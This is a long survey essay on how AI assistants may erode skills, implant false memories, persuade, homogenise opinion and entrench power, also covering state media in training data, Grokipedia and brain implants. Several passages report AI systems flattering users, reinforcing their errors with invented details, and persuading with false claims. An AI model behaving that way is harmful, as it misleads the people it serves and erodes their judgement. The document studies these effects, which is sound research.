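The difficulty of leaving one assistant would matter less to someone who could manage without any. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how well people work without an assistant after using one, in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one experiment, some participants worked on twelve fraction problems with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

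That comparison exaggerated the harm. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet this threshold by copying the assistant's answers. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before anyone could use the assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

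| Second experiment | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used it mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used it for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, which suggests that they had missed out on practice. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in ways that the first test did not detect. People who ignored the assistant (last row) solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than people who never had it. Both groups practised without AI, so the assistant can hardly have caused the difference.

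The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right. The experiments therefore measure an immediate loss of practice and effort, and can't show whether years of use would erode a skill someone already has.

The design of the assistant also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had practised without it. An AI tutor that guided students towards the solution largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, programmers who had access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without it.

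People may not notice when an AI's help has taught them nothing. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Yet they rated their success in those rounds more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Only players who had explained their reasoning to the AI in at least 40% of their messages did better than people who had played without AI.

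The ability to judge claims matters more for politics than skill with fractions. In the four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims more accurately with an AI's help, but their accuracy on new claims without it immediately afterwards declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so fatigue or harder claims could explain the decline.

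Evidence from hospitals covers longer periods. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland before and after doctors began using software that highlights suspicious growths. They looked only at the 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

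Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of procedures before the software was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

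The Norwegian trial weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) fell by an estimated 31%, with a plausible range from 11% to 47%. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The software made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss.

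Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is reducing a population's skill, because companies record what people do with AI but not what they could do without it. A society could rely for decades on experts who trained before AI and find out only as they retired that too few people had learned to replace them.

Even a large loss of skill would not by itself make people dependent on one company, because someone who can't write a letter without AI can use a competitor's assistant.

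### False memories from chatbots and edited pictures

An assistant that keeps a record of someone's life could also affect how they remember it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery and then took a memory test about it. Before the test, three of the four groups answered 25 questions, one group on a form, one to a chatbot with a fixed script and one to a chatbot that ran on a language model. Five of the questions contained false information. One was about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with people's answers, so it praised mistakes and added further false details. This table gives the average share of the five false details that people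 remembered as true.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that the language model's false memories did not fade during the week. But the rate of false memories nearly doubled among people who had not answered misleading questions, so the model's effect, measured as the gap between the two groups, shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points. That is still a large effect for a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes, and people who had talked to the model also remained more confident in their false memories. The chatbot was designed to reinforce errors, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary assistants do this.

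Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested images instead of conversation in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They gave 200 people two minutes to look at 24 images and then, after a short computer game, showed each of four groups a different version of the set. In some versions, AI had altered half of the images, for example by adding soldiers or removing signs of climate change. People who saw the originals a second time misremembered 18.9% of the details in question. Those who saw videos made from the originals misremembered 23.7%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The figure was 31.4% for those who saw altered images and 38.7% for those who saw short videos made from altered images.

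Participants took the memory test in the same session, so nobody knows how long these errors lasted. They saw each original for only about five seconds, and some may have barely noticed a detail and relied on the version they had seen last.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that edited pictures of a protest could change how people remember its size or mood. In Kuran's model, this could make a later revolt less likely, because people who remember a small crowd expect fewer others to join them next time. But participants in the experiments couldn't ask anyone else or check the original pictures, whereas someone who went to a march usually has friends who were there and photographs on her phone. She would lose much of that protection if she and her friends kept their only photographs and messages with one company that could alter them, though neither experiment tested such a case.

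### How often conversations with Claude could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that everyday use of an assistant was harming people's judgement. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, let the assistant make her moral judgements, or let it make decisions that depend on her own values, such as whether to leave a partner. The third risk counted as "moderate" if she regularly handed over some important decisions, and "severe" if she handed over many in different parts of her life.

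| Risk | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements handed over | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.5% | None found |
| Decisions handed over | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The figures in the third column are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed in each category by 1.5 million. They would be too low if the researchers analysed only some of the conversations they found. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice seldom return to the conversation to say so.

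Moderate or severe risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Even small percentages can involve many people. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Sharma and colleagues also had to judge each conversation on its own, so they could not see whether someone's beliefs had shifted over months of use, the effect we would most want to measure in an assistant with memory.

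Commercial pressure could make the problem worse without anyone intending it. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to win approval may encourage such conversations. The share of rated conversations with these risks appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, though a change in who gave ratings might explain it.

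### AI against professional persuaders

The assistant in Sharma's study misled people mostly by agreeing with them too readily. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI tries to change people's minds. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers measured every shift against a control group who had chatted about something non-political.

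| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. In another experiment, where people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised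 the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

If the AI's effect had faded at a steady rate over ten months, it would have lost about 17% of what remained each month. A persuader would need to win back only about two points a month to keep opinion 12.9 points from where it started. A political campaign would have to find each voter again to do this, whereas many people open their assistant every day. The calculation assumes that further conversations on the same subject would keep working, but people might grow tired or suspicious of them.

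### From individual effects to entrenched power

Small changes in the opinions of millions of people can cancel out. Suppose that assistants move every user's opinion on some question by two points. If all users move the same way, average opinion also moves by two points, but if 60% move one way and 40% the other, it moves by only 0.4 points. To entrench a ruler or a company, assistants would have to push most people in the same direction. This is easiest to arrange if there are few providers, and hard to sustain if users can leave.

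A handful of American companies already supply most of the assistants used in North America and Europe, and Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. But these companies compete with one another, and people can also download free models and run them on their own computers. A large number of providers would not guarantee independence. China has registered hundreds of AI services, and all of them answer to the same regulator.

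Where companies compete, their assistants mostly don't push users in a shared direction. In Sharma's study, false beliefs arose mainly because Claude flattered people about what they already thought. Some became surer that intelligence agencies were following them, a belief that a government would not want to spread. Memory can also push users in different directions. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested whether stored facts about a user change which news outlets AI agents cite. A note about houseplants made no detectable difference, but a note that the user was a Republican changed the choice of outlets. A note that the user was a Democrat shifted the choice to the left compared with the houseplant note.

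A company or government could use the same stored facts to bring everyone to a single conclusion, by having the assistant choose the argument most likely to persuade each person. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can also influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would give suppliers power even if every party and campaign had equal access to the best models. Chinese chatbots that avoid questions about Tiananmen Square in 1989 are an existing example.

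Most people can still switch assistants fairly easily. Assistants with free versions cost nothing to try, and a user who changes provider doesn't lose touch with her friends, as she would if she left a social network. Some people leave for political reasons. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions disapproval of OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as one possible motive. A minority would find switching much harder. About one Claude conversation in 400 showed moderate or severe reliance, and some users in those conversations asked for guidance on decisions as basic as whether to shower or eat first.

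### Portability rules in the European Union

Brcic wants laws that would let users take their assistant's complete memory to another provider. European law already provides part of this. Under Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company. They can also have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The right covers data that a company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

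European data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include records of what a person did on a service, but not conclusions the company drew from those records. A user could therefore demand everything she had typed, but perhaps not an assistant's inference that she worries about money. Such inferences are part of what makes memory useful. A new assistant might be able to draw them again from the old chats, so a full export is more valuable than a short summary.

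The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and requires continuous, real-time access to a user's data. The Act applies only to services that the European Commission has designated because of their importance and their owner's size. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but wide use alone does not bring a chatbot under the Act.

An opponent of new rules could reply that competition is already solving the problem. Google and Anthropic built import tools to win users from each other and from OpenAI, without any legal requirement to do so. In the earlier example, importing 80% of a useful memory cut the loss from five months' worth to one month's.

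But these tools depend on the company the user is leaving. Its assistant has to answer the prompt that asks for a summary, and a dominant company could train its assistant to refuse or reply vaguely. The company could also slow down exports. The right to data portability matters most when a company has enough users that it gains more by keeping them than by making it easy for others to join.

Portability also spreads personal information. A user who moves her chats to Gemini leaves a copy with the old provider unless she deletes it. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

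Competition and portability would do little to protect users from a government that controlled every provider. A user could take her memories from one assistant to another and get the same political answers from both, while the police read the copies that each company held. Her only way to avoid this would be to stop using assistants, which would be much harder if she had never learned to write, look things up and judge claims on her own.

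## Language models as a society's reference source

Many people now ask language models the kinds of questions they once took to an encyclopedia or a search engine. Unlike a printed encyclopedia, a language model can change because of its readers, since companies train new versions on text from the web and on users' conversations and ratings. Some of that text repeats what earlier versions told people. If a whole society checks its facts with language models, a model's errors can end up in the writing people would use to correct them.

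### How a view can spread without new evidence

Suppose that 60% of the texts on a disputed point of history take one view and 40% take another, and that a model trained on them always gives the more common answer. Before each update, people replace one text in ten, chosen at random, with a copy of that answer. The minority view's share then falls by a tenth with every update, from 40% to 36% and then to 32.4%. It reaches 14% after ten updates and 5% after twenty, although nobody has found new evidence.

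The minority view shrinks because the model makes the majority view look more common than it is. If the model gave the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, matching their actual shares, copying alone would on average leave those shares unchanged.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a second effect, in which people grow too confident because they mistake their own opinions, repeated back to them, for independent support. In its formal model, one language model and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each of them takes a new, imprecise measurement. The users report their estimates and how sure they are, the language model combines these reports, and the users combine its answer with their own measurements. They do not realise that the answer already contains their earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice, and the language model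 then counts it again.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the model's. Confidence that passes from the users to the model and back is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong value; otherwise, it will eventually find the right one.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so one unit of confidence becomes 4 after one round trip, 16 after two and about a million after ten. New measurements add only a small, steady amount, so they soon make almost no difference. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, and all the echoes together add only a third to the original confidence.

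"Wrong" here means not exactly right. In the example with 100 users and weights of 0.2, the group's final error would typically be less than a tenth of one person's measurement error, because the errors in the users' first measurements mostly cancel out. The danger is much greater if everybody starts with the same mistake, because averaging cannot remove a shared error and the loop keeps later evidence from removing it.

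The threshold also depends on how the weights change as the number of users increases. A model with 100 million users would be far above the threshold if the weights stayed at 0.2, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. If the language model simply averaged its users' reports, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than they trust themselves.

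Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A hundred copies played people with opinions from a debating forum on Reddit, and another played an expert who read all their opinions and gave them a summary. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

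The formal model does not explain that movement, since a group that keeps averaging its opinions should stay near its starting average. The language model that played every part may have been biased. The simulated people also received no new evidence, and their instructions told them how much to trust the expert. The simulation shows that convergence can happen under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

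### A test on ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT's models on a free website over a year. They checked whether users' messages became less varied after a newer version of a model replaced an older one.

To measure variety, they sorted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations into a tree in which related ideas share a branch. Let *T* be the number of concepts in the whole tree. For any two concepts from users' messages, let *B* be the number in the smallest branch that contains both. Then:

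diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

If the tree held a million concepts and every pair's smallest shared branch held a thousand, *T*/*B* would be 1,000 and diversity would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Diversity ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for completely unrelated ones.

The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three updates that the data allowed the researchers to test. They then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between people and for the passage of time. Updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

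This is weak evidence for the loop. The method assumes that nothing else affecting diversity changed course on the same dates, and with only three updates, one coincidence could greatly affect the result. New versions also differ in ability and style, which could change what people ask about without changing what they believe. The loop also requires users' own writing to go into the new versions, and the record does not show how much did. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

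### The trust trap

A personal assistant could hold people back separately, without making them more alike. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine a society in which everyone has an assistant that learns their values. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent values as lists of numbers. *V* stands for what a user values now, *M* for the assistant's estimate of *V*, and *E* for the values that would serve her best in present conditions. In the simplest version:

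change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

The user learns from experience at rate *w*. The assistant updates its estimate, *M*, at rate *λ* and pulls her towards it with strength *α*. Because *M* is an average of her past values, the pull slows her adaptation whenever conditions are changing.

If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up trailing it by (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*), so a stronger pull always leaves her less well adapted. The gap between her and her assistant is only *v*/*λ*, however strong the pull. In the model, users decide whether to rely on an assistant by how well it matches them, so they get no warning that both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

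The table applies these equations to the default settings of their simulations (*w* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.1, *v* = 0.002). The last column assumes instead that conditions change once, suddenly, and then stay constant.

| Assistant's pull (*α*) | User's lag behind conditions | Gap between user and assistant | Chance that she uses it | Steps to recover halfway from a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
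| None | 0.04 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 80 |

Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, because a user who thinks her assistant agrees with her will keep using it even when its estimate is badly out of date.

The assistant has less hold on its user if it updates its estimate faster, or if it reduces its influence when the user has fallen behind. In one simulation, reducing its influence was not enough by itself, because the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values and it pulled the user back towards them once its influence recovered. Updating the estimate faster as well largely prevented this.

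These results assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, an effect Tomašev and colleagues did not measure. In the simplest version, the pull only causes a delay, and the user always catches up if conditions stop changing, provided that *w* and *λ* are above zero. The delay could still slow a whole society if its institutions waited for people's values to change. In an extended version where institutions follow public opinion at the same rate as people learn, conditions change at half their normal speed when assistants have no pull, a third when the pull is 0.1, and a seventh when it is 0.5. None of the simulations includes births or deaths, so they leave out the arrival of younger people with different values.

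Whether the trap would help a ruler depends on when he comes to power. Tomašev and colleagues treat *E* as the right direction of change, but they acknowledge that attachment to old values can protect people when conditions worsen, for instance when a government erodes human rights. Assistants that kept people to democratic habits would hinder a new dictator, but once his regime had shaped a generation's values, the same assistants would help preserve them. The remedy is also risky, because someone has to tell the assistant what *E* is, and a government that chose it could use it to steer everyone.

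### State media in training data

A government can influence a model it doesn't control by writing much of what the model learns from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with news articles that the Communist Party had scripted or distributed through an official study app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers could not remove most of them by blocking those sites.

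The team tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text had smaller effects.

Companies do not publish their training data, so the evidence on commercial models is indirect. When Waight and colleagues supplied the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. Across 37 countries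 whose national language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in that language, relative to their English answers, were more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom. The team later found the same pattern in newer models.

Each result has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government without any prompting from the party, and countries with less press freedom differ from the rest in many ways. The extra training shows that scripted articles can shift answers more than other Chinese text does, but it used only one small model and a high concentration of the text. Together, the studies are good evidence that state media already affect commercial models, but they don't show by how much. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments were writing for people,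 but they worry that governments will now start writing for models.

The loop would reduce that effort. In the first example above, a government whose view had 40 texts out of 100 could publish 21 more and take a narrow lead. Every later update would then favour its view, even if it published nothing more.

Small languages are the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. Censorship strengthens the effect by removing competing accounts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian law suppresses statements that contradict the official account, so Russian text on some subjects reflects only one view. The model's developers filter such material out, which protects users from the Russian state's influence but also leaves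 the developers to decide which Russian texts count as propaganda.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by one model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides which corrections from readers to accept, so whoever controls Grok could change every article at once. By contrast, almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

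So far, Grokipedia's articles are similar to Wikipedia's on average. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the 885,279 articles available at Grokipedia's launch with their Wikipedia counterparts. Those under a Creative Commons licence were 90% similar on average, and the others were 77% similar. Grokipedia cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of them were reliable. The paper judged reliability partly by categories that Wikipedia's editors had drawn up. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

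*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that earlier studies found poorer sourcing and greater divergence between the two encyclopedias in political and controversial articles. One of those studies concluded that both mostly framed issues in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Adair (2026) criticizes Grokipedia's errors in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, but thinks AI is good at finding obscure details that Wikipedia could use.

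By February 2026, Grok was both submitting most of the suggested edits to Grokipedia and deciding whether to accept them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no changes to any article after 24 April. When they suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, they got no decision. By August, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting. According to Lawfare's summary of a discussion with DiResta, a mass rewrite in March had also broken the links between edits and the text they referred to, so the site now listed some accepted edits as "rejected". TecnoAndroid's *Grokipedia è tornata online* reports that the site is active again and has more than six million articles.

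The breakdown looks more like neglect than manipulation, but it shows that an encyclopedia run by one company can stop correcting itself and misreport its own history without most readers noticing. Wikipedia publishes the full history of its articles for anyone to copy.

Grokipedia could matter even if few people read it, because other companies' models use it as a source. *When AI cites AI! ChatGPT starts citing Elon Musk’s Grokipedia for answers* (Divya, 2026) describes a test by The Guardian in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times. The model cited it on little-known subjects, such as the ownership of an Iranian foundation, but did not cite it on controversies where critics had already found fault with the site. Errors about little-known subjects are the hardest to catch because there are few other sources to check them against. The overall scale is still small. *Grokipedia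 vs Wikipedia* (Everything-PR, 2026), an article on a marketing site, reports 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia.

### What works against uniformity

Competition between models helps if they learn from different people. In the example from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, 100 users of one model gave a product of 4, above the threshold of 1. If those users were split evenly among five models, and each model learned only from its own 20 users, the product for each would be 0.8 and the group would find the right answer. But if all five models learned from everybody's writing, the product would be 4 again. Real companies draw on much of the same web, so their models are less independent than models that learn only from their own users.

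Many assistants now search the web before they answer. This lets them report events more recent than their training data, and users can follow the links to check the answers. But search finds what is available, which gives state media an advantage. Waight and colleagues say state media often keep their articles free, while many other news outlets charge. Search can also bring one model's writing to another model's users, as happens when assistants cite Grokipedia.

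Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short dialogues with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months. This counts against the strongest version of the lock-in hypothesis, because people became less confident in views they had held firmly. The result is less reassuring when a model's owner wants to mislead people, since AI can also persuade them with false claims.

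Archives limit the damage to memory. Libraries hold printed books, and several organisations keep dated copies of the web from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so a view that had disappeared from everyday use would still be in the record. A developer could train a model on only this older text and compare its answers with those of current models. But as with the 1989 killings in China, the record helps only if somebody has a reason to look for it.

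### Telling temporary uniformity from lasting loss

A fall in the variety of opinions does not show that a society has lost anything, because people may agree when the evidence is good. Almost everyone accepts that smoking causes cancer, and a model that repeats this does not prevent them from changing their minds. Even if a model did make opinions more uniform, the effect might disappear once people stopped using it.

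The most informative study would test whether a language model's effect on its users' opinions lasts after they stop using it. Researchers could recruit long-term users of one model and randomly assign half of them to spend a year with a model trained on different sources. Both groups would then see the same strong evidence against a view that the first model's answers support. If the group that switched had more varied opinions than the other group and responded more readily to the evidence, the uniformity was temporary. If both groups' opinions were still equally uniform and equally unaffected by the evidence, the first model's effect had lasted at least a year after people stopped using it. A third group that had never relied on a language model would show whether the evidence was strong enough to change anyone's mind.

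A similar test would work on the models. A company could remove machine-written text from its training data and see whether the next version restored minority views to their earlier share. If it did not, the remaining human writing must have changed too.

Even if today's adults recovered, later generations might not. Today's adults learned about the world from teachers, books and newspapers before they used a language model, and can fall back on what they remember. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people who had relied on models since childhood, and by then it may be difficult to find a third group to compare them with.

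## Brain-computer interfaces and permanent dictatorship

The technologies in the earlier sections influence people through what they see, hear and read, whereas a brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, stimulates it, or both. Rafferty (2020) argued in a forum post, *A new x-risk factor*, that BCIs could make dictatorship permanent. A journal version (Rafferty, 2021) makes the same case without the post's numerical estimates. No government has controlled its people with implants, so the argument rests on what future devices might do. Evidence from today's BCI patients is relevant to only part of the argument.

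### How implants could protect a dictator

Rafferty argues that BCIs would expose the hidden sceptics inside the ruling party, whom Caplan saw as the main danger to a totalitarian state. If a device could detect both a thought and the emotion that came with it, the police could learn how an official felt about the leader before the official had told anyone. Rafferty expects companies to collect such data to improve their products, and governments to demand it from them.

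Rafferty worries more about devices that stimulate the brain. A state could cause pain whenever software detected a forbidden thought. With finer control, it could suppress anger at the government or produce affection for it, leaving no dissent to detect. The police could also put an implant in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead them to her friends. Rebels could never fully trust one another, because any of them might be captured and changed. Shooting protesters often turns more people against a government, but Rafferty thinks a state with this much control over emotions would not face such a backlash.

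Unlike Caplan, Rafferty thinks such a state would not need to rule the whole world to be safe. People with artificially fixed loyalties could see a richer country without being tempted by it, and nuclear weapons would deter invaders.

Even with nuclear weapons, a stagnant economy could still fall behind, and a rival with much better technology might eventually find a way around the weapons. The implants would also create a new way to seize power. Stalin's heirs had to win over the party and the army, but in Rafferty's state a plotter might only need to control the software that determines whom everyone is loyal to. Rafferty answers that a successful plotter would probably keep the system and use it himself, so the dictatorship would be entrenched even though the ruler could be replaced.

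### Mortal democracies and immortal dictatorships

Rafferty's most original claim is that if BCIs stopped dictatorships from becoming democracies, but didn't stop democracies from becoming dictatorships, every country would eventually be a dictatorship. At present, countries sometimes change in either direction. In a world where "democracies are mortal but dictatorships live forever", as he puts it, the number of democracies could only fall.

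A simple model makes the claim precise. Suppose that in any century each democracy has a chance *a* of becoming a dictatorship, and each dictatorship has a chance *b* of becoming a democracy. If *D* is the share of countries that are democracies now, the expected share a century later is:

new *D* = *D*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *D*)*b*

The share of democracies, *D*, stops changing when equal numbers move in each direction, so that *Da* = (1 − *D*)*b*. Solving for *D* gives the long-run share, *b*/(*a* + *b*). Every century, the difference between the current share and the long-run share is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. The chances in this table are invented.

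| Democracies that fall per century (*a*) | Dictatorships that fall per century (*b*) | Long-run share of democracies | Time to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 75% | about 140 years |
| 10% | 0.3% | about 3% | about 640 years |
| 10% | 0 | None | about 660 years |

Rafferty's conclusion strictly follows from his assumptions only if *b* is exactly zero. With *b* at 0.3%, about five of the world's countries would be democracies at any one time, though not always the same five. Those few could matter a great deal if Caplan is right about how comparison affects officials elsewhere.

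The change would also be slow. If 75% of countries were democracies when *b* fell to 0.3%, the share would still be about 45% after five hundred years and 27% after a thousand. Democracies might be more fragile than the table's figures imply, since Rafferty notes that they have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. If 30% of democracies fell each century and no dictatorship ever did, half would be gone in about two hundred years.

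The model leaves out the time a new dictator would need to put implants in people's heads. If this took twenty years, a ruler with an ordinary 2% yearly risk of losing power would have about a one in three chance of losing it before he finished. That would delay the outcome without changing it. The model also treats countries as independent of one another, although the collapse of communism in 1989 spread from country to country. The remaining democracies might cooperate more closely as their number fell, or they might lose allies and trade and become easier to overthrow.

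### Rafferty's estimate for the next century

In his post, Rafferty multiplied five probabilities to estimate the chance that BCIs will lead to permanent global totalitarianism within a hundred years. He called the lower set of figures conservative.

| What would have to happen | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently powerful BCIs are developed and widely adopted | 70% | 85% |
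| At least one government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
| Such rule spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **0.85%** | **5.4%** |

Rafferty arrived at the 70% estimate for development by comparing two surveys from 2011. In one, 86% of BCI researchers expected devices for healthy users to be on sale within ten years. The other gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2100, and Rafferty thought BCIs would be easier to build than AGI. The BCI researchers were right in the sense that anyone can now buy a headset that picks up weak electrical signals through the scalp. But a device that reads political opinions is a very different product, and AI has advanced much faster than brain implants since 2011.

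For the second factor, Rafferty imagined a government that controlled about 20% of its people through BCIs. Dictators would clearly have a motive. He counted 91 countries under authoritarian or partly authoritarian governments in 2019, more than half of those ranked, and any one of them would be enough. But the estimate also requires a government to succeed, which depends on what the devices can do.

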